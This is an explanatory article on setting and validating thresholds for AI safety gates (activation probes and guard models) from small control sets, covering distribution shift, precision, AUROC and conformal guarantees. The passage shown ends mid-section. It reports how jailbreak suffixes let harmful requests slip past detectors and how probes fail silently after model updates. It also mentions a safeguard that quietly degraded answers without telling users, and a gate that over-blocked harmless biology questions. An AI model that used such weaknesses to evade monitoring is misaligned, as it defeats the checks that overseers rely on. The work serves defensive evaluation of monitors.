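# Do safety gate thresholds set on small control sets survive distribution shift?

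## What a threshold fixes and what can change beneath it

A safety gate is an automated check on an AI system's inputs or outputs. It scores each item, such as a user's request or a model's answer, for how likely it is to be harmful, and acts when the score exceeds a threshold. It may refuse the request, switch to a less capable model, or send the item to a second check for closer inspection.

The detector is the component that produces the score. It can be a guard model, which is a separate model trained or prompted to classify text as safe or unsafe, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses both. A probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange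 to a guard model, then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Escalation has almost no effect on an honest user, so the probe's threshold can be much lower than one that triggers refusals.

The operator usually sets the threshold using a control set of labelled harmful and harmless examples that weren't used to train the detector. The common method is to choose a target, such as flagging 1% of harmless items, then score the harmless examples and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) write the threshold for a target rate α as the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores. The harmful examples don't enter this formula, and the operator uses them only to measure how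 much harm the gate would flag at that threshold.

So the only thing a threshold really fixes is a point on the score scale. The error rates depend on where the scores fall around that point, and the scores in deployment need not fall where the control set's did. (A small control set also brings sampling error, even if nothing changes.)

### Two bell curves

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful items are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless items and 3 for harmful ones. Real scores are rarely this tidy, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

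With the threshold at 2.33, about 1% of the harmless curve lies above it (the **false positive rate**), as does about 75% of the harmful curve (the **recall**). The gate lets through the other 25% of harmful items (the **miss rate**). If the operator's target false positive rate was 1%, the gate's realised rate, meaning its rate on the data at hand, matches the target as long as the harmless curve stays the same.

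None of these rates depends on how common harm is. **Precision** does. It is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and it needs one more number, the **base rate**: the share of all traffic that is harmful. With base rate π,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

In a million items with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the gate would flag about 750 of the 1,000 harmful items and about 10,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 7%. On a control set that is half harmful, the same detector and threshold would have a precision of 99%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain too many threats.

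Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, because intrusions are so rare. Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complained that the field still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate has to be.

### Why a good ranking can hide a bad gate

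Researchers often summarize a detector with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means every harmful item scores above every harmless one. The two bell curves give an AUROC of 0.983, yet the gate still lets through a quarter of the harmful items.

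The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. A gate with a 1% false positive rate operates near the left edge of that curve. The range from 0% to 1% is one hundredth of the total width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that flags no harmful items in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Something close to this happens with real detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with stored harmless and malicious examples. They ran it on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. With Llama-3 as the underlying model and a target false positive rate of 5%, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family but flagged only 0.2% of its prompts, at a realised false positive rate of 3.2%. If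 the scores for harmless prompts and jailbreaks had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have given a recall of about 55% at that rate. The AUROC was therefore a poor guide to how many of these jailbreaks the gate caught.

The same family on Llama-2 shows how much detection can depend on the exact threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks scored just under the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught them, but lowering the threshold can't fix a detector that ranks an attack below ordinary prompts. AUROC is good for distinguishing these two situations, and it remains a reasonable way to compare detectors before anyone has picked a threshold.

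A detector's AUROC can change with the population it is measured on. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that the pooled figure includes comparisons between a harmful item from one group and a harmless item from another. Changing the proportions of the groups can therefore change the AUROC, even if the scores within every group stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) identifies a different problem. For a calibrated score, AUROC equals accuracy averaged over a range of base rates, and the detector's own scores determine that range. An operator who knows the base rate of their traffic cannot include it in the calculation.

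### What can change

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found half a dozen names in use for roughly the same problem and proposed a single definition, under which dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use. For a gate, distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between the control set and live traffic. Such a shift undermines exchangeability, the assumption that control and deployment items could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. Many statistical guarantees rely on this assumption.

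We can predict very little about what will go wrong from knowing only that the distribution shifted. In the table, the threshold stays at 2.33 and one thing changes at a time, starting from a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| What changes | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 75% | 7.0% | 0.983 |
| New harmless traffic: harmless mean rises to 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 2.2% | 0.961 |
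| New kinds of harm: harmful mean falls to 2 | 1.0% | 37% | 3.6% | 0.921 |
| Base rate falls to 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.7% | 0.983 |
| "Harmful" widens to cover 500 more items per million, which score like harmless ones | 1.0% | 50% | 7.0% | 0.822 |
| Model update raises every score by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 2.6% | 0.983 |
| Model update lowers every score by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 46% | 0.983 |

**New harmless traffic** changes the false positive rate but not recall. It appears when people start using a system for something the control set lacks, such as another language or a technical profession. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first published classifiers against chemical and biological misuse flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. The questions in both sets are harmless,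 and an operator who had tested only on MMLU would not have known that the false positive rate on GPQA was so much higher.

**New kinds of harm** change recall but not the false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests in a common jailbreak template and ran them through MTK on Llama-3 with and without an attack suffix, a string of text added to the end. The gate flagged 96.9% of them without the suffix and 0.7% with it. The requests and the threshold were the same both times, and nothing about harmless users had changed.

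Statisticians mostly classify these two as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule for labeling them stays the same. Definitions vary, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also requires the distribution of inputs within the classes to change. It distinguishes global covariate shift from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of the data. Local shift is probably more common for gates, since a new attack or group of users adds to the existing traffic without replacing it.

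**A changed base rate**, or prior probability shift, leaves both error rates unchanged but changes precision, and so how useful a flag is to whoever has to act on it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) likewise contrasts precision, which depends on the base rate, with summaries of the ROC curve, which don't. The base rates in the table are realistic. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, before any outer safeguards, and estimated that about 8.6 turns in 100,000 (about 1 in 12,000) would break its harassment policy. Its estimate for disallowed sexual content was 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400). The labels came from an automatic grader, which may itself be imprecise on behaviour this rare.

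**A changed meaning of "harmful"** is what Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift, which they rank as the hardest of the standard types of shift to deal with. Every item keeps its score and the gate flags the same items, but some of its decisions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If an operator prohibits more content, some items the gate correctly let through become misses, and if it prohibits less, some correct flags become false positives. A company may also change the rules and the detector together. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this for the biology gate on Claude Fable 5, which hands flagged requests to the less capable Opus 5. The company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, then retrained the classifier on them. A control set labeled under the old rules can't properly test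 a gate like that until someone relabels the set.

**The scoring function** can change even when the traffic doesn't. A probe computes its score from a particular model's activations, so when the company updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations and gets a different score. If every score shifts by the same amount, the ranking of items and the AUROC stay the same. But because the threshold is fixed, one error rate rises and the other falls.

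In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on the older versions of public models and set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then froze both and scored the same prompts through the newer versions. Of 18 tests on 16 updates, 10 "failed closed", meaning the false positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall rose in all ten, as expected if scores for harmful prompts drift upwards along with those for harmless ones. AUROC, which measures ranking, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests, so a team that checked only AUROC would have concluded that the probes were fine.

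One update, from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, "failed open". The false positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its previous value and recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC slipped from 0.978 to 0.973. The uniform drop of one standard deviation in the last row of the table gives nearly the same result.

Updates can also damage the ranking itself. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. AUROC understates the loss at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the median change for probes that detect harmful prompts was −0.024 in AUROC and −0.10 in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

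### Who notices

A person whose request triggers a false positive knows the request was innocent and can complain. When the gate misses a request, it does nothing and the sender gets what they wanted, so they have no reason to complain.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a gate that blocked almost all biology questions. It expected many false positives and accepted them because the alternative might be catastrophic. Complaints came quickly. Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users had sessions stop halfway through a task. In August 2026 Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. It gave no figure for misses, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

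The bell curves show the imbalance. When the harmless mean rises to 0.5, flags per million items go from about 10,700 to about 34,000, which no operator could overlook. When the harmful mean falls to 2, misses go from about 250 to about 630, but the number of flags drops by less than 4%. The worst case is an update that lowers every score by 1. Misses again rise to about 630, but false positives fall from about 10,000 to about 430 and precision climbs from 7% to 46%. Users are happier, and reviewers find that a much larger share of flags are genuine. The gate has improved on every measure the operator sees by default. To discover the extra misses, someone would have to search the roughly 999,000 items the gate let through.

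Users are likely to complain about false positives only if they can tell that the gate acted. In June 2026 Anthropic's documentation disclosed that its newest models would limit their effectiveness on requests related to frontier AI development, without notifying the user. Willison (2026) records the outcry and the company's decision to make the safeguard visible. Until then, a researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have got a worse answer and had no particular reason to blame a gate.

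## How much a small control set can promise

A gate can miss its target even when the control set and the live traffic come from the same source and the detector hasn't changed, because a few hundred examples give only a rough estimate of where the top 1% of scores begins. An operator who doesn't know how large this sampling error is will eventually mistake it for distribution shift.

### Placing the threshold

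The operator first has to decide how many false positives they will put up with to avoid one miss. One way is to put a price on each error. With base rate π, the average cost per item is

π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false positive rate × cost of a false positive,

and the best threshold is whichever one makes this smallest. Take the two bell curves again, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless items, is the best choice if a miss costs about 84 times as much as a false positive. If harm were ten times rarer, a miss would have to cost about 840 times as much to justify the same threshold.

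Few operators know their base rate that well, and fewer can quantify the harm of a miss, so setting a limit on false positives is usually easier. If 20,000 requests arrive each day and reviewers can look at 200 flags, the limit is about 1%.

The operator then sorts the harmless scores from highest to lowest and counts down as far as the budget allows. With 200 harmless examples and a 1% budget, two may lie above the threshold, so the operator sets it at the third-highest score and the gate flags anything strictly higher. The operator uses the harmful examples only after this, to estimate recall.

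### Where the true rate could be

The true false positive rate is the share of all harmless traffic that scores above the threshold. We can't determine it precisely from 200 examples, but we can calculate exactly how it varies from one control set to the next.

The "tail share" of a harmless score is the fraction of all harmless traffic that scores higher. If there are no ties, tail shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of scores, so 30% of harmless items have a tail share below 30%. Higher scores have smaller tail shares, so the k-th highest of n harmless scores has the k-th smallest tail share. If a gate's threshold is set at that score, its true false positive rate equals that tail share.

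The problem is now about n independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For the k-th smallest to land at u, k − 1 of the others must fall below u and n − k above it, so its probability density is proportional to u^(k−1) × (1 − u)^(n−k). This is the **Beta(k, n + 1 − k)** distribution, and its mean is k/(n + 1). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same result and credits it to Vladimir Vovk. Ties are common if a guard model grades on a short scale, and they make the result a bound. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), there are then no more false positives than the Beta distribution implies.

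For the gate with 200 examples and two flags, k is 3 and the true rate follows Beta(3, 198), which has a mean of about 1.5% and a 90% range of roughly 0.4% to 3.1%. The mean is above 1% because 200 scores divide the harmless traffic into 201 slices of equal average size, and three of those slices lie above the third-highest score. The true rate has about a 68% chance of exceeding the 1% target.

Across this range, the gate could produce anywhere from 4,000 to 31,000 false positives per million harmless items. If the scores follow the bell curves, recall also varies, from about 64% at the low end of the range to 87% at the high end. When the harmless mean rose by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate went from 1% to 3.4%. An unlucky control set can raise the rate nearly as much without any shift, so an operator who targeted 1% and sees 3% in the first week has learned very little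 about whether the traffic differs from the control set.

Raising the threshold to the second-highest score lowers the mean to just under 1%, but about 40% of control sets would still give a true rate above 1%. Basic conformal prediction offers this kind of guarantee about the average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts it with a stricter guarantee that holds for all but a chosen share of control sets.

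*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes. In its illustration, which has a target error rate of 10%, that many examples typically keep the true rate between 8% and 12%. At a target of 1%, the 90% range for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.6%, so the highest plausible rate is about three times the lowest. This relative spread depends on how many examples lie above the threshold, and at a target of 1% only about ten do.

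### How many harmless examples a promise needs

Operators often want to make a firmer claim, such as "we are 95% confident that this gate flags no more than 1% of harmless traffic". Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a rule for this. Neyman-Pearson classification caps the more important type of error and minimizes the other within that limit.

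The usual method chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the measured false positive rate at or below a target. A simulation tested this method with a 5% target on 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 items split about evenly between two bell curves. The true rate was above 5% in about half the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several subsets of the data, did no better. This isn't surprising, since the true rate should exceed the target about half the time when the threshold is set to hit the target exactly.

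The fix is to aim lower by the right amount. With the threshold at the k-th highest of n harmless scores, the true rate exceeds a ceiling α only if fewer than k of the control scores fall in the top α of harmless traffic. Each score falls there with probability α, so the chance of breaking the promise is the binomial sum

P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

The operator picks the largest k that keeps this sum at or below δ, the risk they are willing to run. The most cautious choice is k = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score, and the sum is then just (1 − α)^n. If even that is larger than δ, the control set is too small for the promise. The minimum size is therefore

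n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 harmless examples, and guaranteeing at most 1% with the same confidence takes 299. With 200 examples, the false positive rate has a 13% chance of exceeding 1% even at the most cautious threshold.

Using the minimum control set size also lowers recall, because the gate can't flag any control items. The table shows the recall possible when the false positive rate must be at most 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the scores follow the bell curves. The last column gives recall at the average actual false positive rate for each control set size.

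| Harmless examples | Control items the gate may flag | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4 (0.4%) | 66% |
| 10,000 | 83 (0.83%) | 73% |
| No limit | 1% | 75% |

A gate with a threshold set on a small control set can still keep to its promised false alarm rate, but it may miss more harmful inputs. Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, and adding another 9,000 may be the simplest way for an operator to gain seven points of recall.

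The rule holds only if the examples that set the threshold play no part in training the detector and every example is an independent draw from the same distribution. Tong and colleagues list the second condition as a limitation. More examples of the same kind don't help with kinds of traffic that the control set leaves out, so which examples an operator collects can matter more than how many.

Some published guarantees are much looser than they need to be. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to bound the false positive rate of a safety detector. If the operator sets the threshold to flag a share q of m harmless examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

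q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m).

With 200 examples, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the second term (the margin) is 9.6 percentage points, so the operator could promise only a rate of at most 10.6%. The Beta distribution gives at most 3.1% for the same gate. Promising 1% with the first method would take more than 18,000 examples, because with fewer the margin alone exceeds 1 percentage point.

The inequality is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is greatest. Because of this coverage, the bound still holds if the operator looks at the scores before choosing a target. There is no reason to use the inequality for a single target chosen in advance. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, similarly derives an exact binomial guarantee alongside a simpler bound that he calls somewhat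 crude.

### How little a few harmful examples show

None of this limits the miss rate, as Chen and colleagues point out. That rate depends on where the harmful scores fall, and the operator usually has far fewer of those.

If the gate catches 19 of 20 harmful examples, its measured recall is 95%. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every true recall reasonably consistent with that count. At 95% confidence, it runs from about 75% to 99.9%, so the gate might miss as few as one harmful item in a thousand or as many as one in four.

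If a gate catches all 30 harmful examples in a control set, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that its true miss rate is at most 9.5%. With a miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)^30, which falls to 5% when m reaches 9.5%. The same arithmetic applies to harmless examples. To promise 95% recall with 95% confidence, an operator needs 59 harmful examples and has to catch every one. Promising 99% recall takes 299.

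The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, fails badly here. For 19 of 20 it runs from 85% to 105%, and for 30 of 30 it has no width at all, as if recall were certain to be perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known answers. Even with 100 examples, the nominal 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every recall as equally likely, and consider the exact interval a little too wide. For 19 of 20 the Wilson interval is about 76% to 99%, so the choice between it and the exact interval hardly matters, and either takes only a few lines of code.

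If misses matter more than false positives, the operator can reverse the Neyman-Pearson rule by sorting the scores of harmful cases and promising a ceiling on the miss rate, with no ceiling on the false positive rate. Tong and colleagues did this with historical data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations came before an outbreak. For the best of their three models, they suggested that a forecaster who can tolerate false alarms in up to 40% of the quiet cases might reasonably promise, with 90% confidence, to miss no more than 20% of outbreaks. That is a modest promise from half a century of records, and I expect many safety teams to be in the same position with the harms they care most about.

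### Ordinary mistakes

These figures depend on the examples being fresh, independent and scored the way the gate will score live traffic. In practice, each of these conditions often fails.

A team that builds a probe has to pick a layer of the model to read, a random seed for training and a threshold. If it picks the combination that scores best on the control set and then reports that score, some of the score is luck. Suppose ten seeds all give a true recall of 80%, and the team tests each on the same 30 harmful examples. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average. Seeds tend to make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the best score would still be too high on average.

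*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measures the effect on real activations. A random direction should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but choosing the best layer for it raised this to 0.71. The probe under study scored 0.95, which is still good but should be compared with 0.71 rather than 0.5. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models of brain recordings, where choosing the layer on the test data raised the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

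The simplest remedy is to make these choices on the training data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does by cross-validating each of 32 layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples for a probe with 8,192 inputs, so the probe could fit the training data perfectly even if the inputs had no real relation to the labels. It therefore tuned the probe in an inner round of cross-validation and scored it in an outer one, then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how well the probe scored by chance.

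The operator should fix every other part of the gate first, then set the threshold on harmless examples that nobody has used before. If that isn't possible, they can account for choosing among candidates by dividing the risk δ among them. With ten candidate detectors, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence then takes 528 harmless examples, up from 299.

Counting near-duplicate prompts as separate examples overstates the effective size of a control set. People often produce test prompts by filling in templates, and a gate that catches one prompt from a template will probably catch the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of examples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of examples per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per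 template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a control set of 200 prompts gives about as much information as 59 independent ones.

Public safety datasets can be much more repetitive than that. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench were near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. *FUSE* (2026) found less repetition in its own 200 harm queries. It counted 162 as effectively unique, so an interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.11. All the redundant queries came from one of its four sources.

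Removing duplicates first is better than correcting the interval afterwards, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for clusters also fails on small datasets. Near-copies do even more harm when they are split between the training and control data, because the gate is then partly tested on near-copies of its training examples. Keeping all examples from the same template on one side of the split prevents this.

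A probe usually scores each token (the word or word fragment that a model reads and writes), while the gate decides about a whole response, so a false positive rate set on tokens doesn't carry over to responses. If 1% of harmless tokens exceed the threshold and the gate acts whenever any token does, it would act on about 99% of harmless 500-token responses, assuming tokens were independent. They aren't, but the actual rate would still be far above 1%.

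An error in setting the threshold can be hard to spot. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to replicate a well-known lie-detection probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could match that figure only by copying an apparent slip in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses, but the probe judged each response by its average token score. When they set the threshold on those averages instead, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

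Correcting the threshold lowered recall by 23 points with the same probe and data, so the corrected threshold must have been higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the calibration responses. Averages vary less than single-token scores, so pooling tokens would normally make the threshold too high. But pooling also gives long responses more weight than short ones, which makes the threshold too low if the short responses score high. That may have happened here.

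### Training on harmful examples or testing on them

An operator with ten examples of a rare harm has to decide how to divide them between training the detector and measuring its recall, because those used for training can't give an unbiased estimate of it.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 150 positive examples, meaning examples of the thing to detect. One task was to spot spam in the Enron-Spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b. The other was to spot dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own knowledge. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set, with equally few negatives, to an imbalanced one that used every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They measured AUROC, and recall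 at a 1% false positive rate, on separate balanced test sets.

Extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce. The table gives the average gain from imbalanced training for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| SMS spam (trained on Enron-Spam) | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
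| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam (trained on Enron-Spam) | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The benefit mostly disappears on text messages, which were not in the probes' training data. Recall gets worse there even where AUROC improves slightly, and the drop in recall matters more for a gate because a gate runs at a fixed threshold.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positives in the style of the real ones. On the Enron emails, doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by about 0.10, roughly what they would expect from doubling the real examples. Increasing the number ten or twenty times made results worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails.

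These results are a decent reason to train on the few real positives available. Going from five to ten in training would add about ten points of recall on the spam task. We would learn very little from holding back those extra five for testing, because even if the gate caught all of them, a miss rate of 45% would still be plausible. If ten were held back and the gate caught them all, a miss rate of 26% would still be plausible.

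But "reliable" in the title is too strong. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The averages cover only the five best-performing probes, and someone with three examples of a real harm can't know in advance which five those will be. The researchers could measure recall only because they had plenty of other labelled spam and dishonest answers, and the operator of a real gate doesn't have such a reserve.

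Another option is to train on harmless data alone and save every harmful example for later. Chen and colleagues did this by flagging activations that look unusual compared with those from safe text. On the five larger models they tested, this approach had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.08 lower than a probe trained on labelled harm. The gap was much larger at a working threshold. On Llama-3 8B, at a 5% false positive rate, the best such detector caught 46% of unsafe items, compared with 91% for the trained probe.

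A few dozen harmful examples or fewer are usually better used for training. Cross-validation, which trains on most of the examples and tests on the rest in turn, can give a rough estimate of recall, but the operator shouldn't present it as a guarantee. With a hundred or more examples, it makes sense to set aside at least 59, because that is the smallest number for which catching every one supports a promise of 95% recall.

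## Guarantees from conformal methods, and what shift does to them

Conformal prediction methods turn any detector's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. For a simple gate, they give nearly the same thresholds as counting down from the highest harmless score, but they add a proof of the error rate that needs only one assumption, exchangeability. This lets us see exactly what an operator loses when live traffic stops resembling the control set, and which repairs might work.

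### Ranking a new item among the control scores

The "split" version of the method keeps the control set separate from the detector's training data. When an item with score s arrives, the gate computes

p = (1 + number of harmless control scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and flags the item if p is no larger than the target rate α. With 200 harmless examples and a 1% target, p is small enough only if at most one control score is as high as the new one, so the threshold is the second-highest control score.

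To see why this keeps false positives below 1%, suppose that the new item is harmless and no two scores are equal. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Put the new score together with the 200 control scores, and imagine seeing the 201 numbers without knowing which one belongs to the new item.
2. Under exchangeability, the new item is equally likely to have any of the 201 scores.
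3. The gate flags the new item only if it has one of the top two scores. The chance of that is 2/201, or just under 1%.
4. This is true whatever the 201 numbers are, so it is also true on average.

The argument holds for any score distribution and any detector, good or bad. A detector that scored items at random would have the same false positive rate and would catch about 1% of harmful items. Tied scores can only lower the false positive rate. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless examples, so a 1% target requires at least 99 of them. With fewer, the gate can never flag anything.

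This limits only false positives. To limit misses instead, an operator can reverse the ranking and use harmful examples, as with the Neyman-Pearson rule. With 30 harmful examples and a 10% target, only items below the third-lowest harmful score get through, and a new harmful item has a 3/31 chance (about 9.7%) of being one of them. Limiting misses can mean flagging many harmless items. With the two bell curves, a gate that misses only 1% of harmful items would flag 25% of harmless ones.

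An operator can also use both thresholds at once. In the bell-curve example, 1% targets put the harmless threshold at 2.33 and the harmful one at 0.67. The scores of 24% of harmless items and 24% of harmful ones fall between the two, where neither label can be ruled out. In conformal methods, the labels that remain plausible for an item are its **prediction set**, and the share of items whose set contains the true label is the **coverage**. A gate could send any item with both labels in its set to a second check.

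Calibrating on harmless and harmful items pooled together is a bad idea when harm is rare. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that labels everything harmless has 99.9% coverage but misses every harmful item.

### What the average hides

The 1% is an average over control sets, so an unlucky one can still give a higher rate. It is also an average over items, so a gate could meet a 1% target exactly while flagging 0.5% of the harmless requests in English, which make up 95% of traffic, and 10.5% of those in other languages. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, without giving uselessly wide answers. For a gate, that would mean flagging almost nothing. An operator can instead name some groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. A 1% target then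 requires at least 99 harmless examples from every group.

### Errors that aren't yes or no

So far an error has been a wrong decision about one item. An operator may care instead about the share of harmful messages that get through in a conversation, or about whether any did. **Conformal risk control** handles errors like these. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the gate gets more cautious. The operator picks the least cautious setting for which

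(total loss on the control set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next exchangeable item is then at most α. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new item.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check medical summaries written by a language model. The system flags sentences that the source does not seem to support, and a document counts as a failure if the system misses even one unsupported sentence. With a target failure rate of 15%, up to 51 of the 350 control documents may fail.

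**Learn-then-Test** is for gates with more than one threshold. For each combination of thresholds, the operator tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The tests follow an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most cautious combination, and stop at the first one that the data can't show to be safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination that passed has a true risk of at most α, so the operator can choose whichever is cheapest to run. Like the Neyman-Pearson rule, the method limits the chance that a control set leads to thresholds with too high a risk, rather than just limiting the average risk over control sets, and it needs the same minimum number of examples.

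CARE uses Learn-then-Test to find important source sentences that a summary left out. It shows a sentence to the clinician only if one score marks it as important and another marks it as missing from the summary. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added an uncalibrated second threshold, the average share of omissions that CARE failed to show rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset, against a target of 15%. A safety gate has the same structure when a probe selects which items a guard model sees. A harmful item gets through if either stage passes it, so a miss rate guaranteed for the probe doesn't hold for the two stages together.

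All of these guarantees are relative to the labels in the control set. In CARE, those labels came from GPT-5. On 15 annotated doctor-patient conversations, the system failed to show 3.3% of omissions based on GPT-5's labels, but 6.7% based on one clinician's labels and 21.0% based on another's. The sample is tiny, and the two clinicians also disagreed about what counted as an omission.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) defines the risk of a response as one minus the probability that the guard model gives to "safe", and certifies an upper limit on this risk. A jailbroken response that the guard model wrongly scores as safe would count as low-risk, so the certificate applies to the guard model's scores and shouldn't be read as a limit on harm.

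### How quickly a 1% promise empties

If the threshold stays fixed while the harmless traffic changes, two simple bounds limit how high the false positive rate can get.

The **total variation distance** between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of items. "Everything the gate flags" is a set of items. Its probability can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance:

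new false positive rate ≤ old false positive rate + total variation distance.

The other limit uses the **density ratio**, which is how much more probable an item is in deployment than in the control set. If the ratio is never above M, no set of items can become more than M times as probable, so

new false positive rate ≤ M × old false positive rate.

Both work for the miss rate too, with harmful items in place of harmless ones. For a gate with a false positive rate of exactly 1%, they give:

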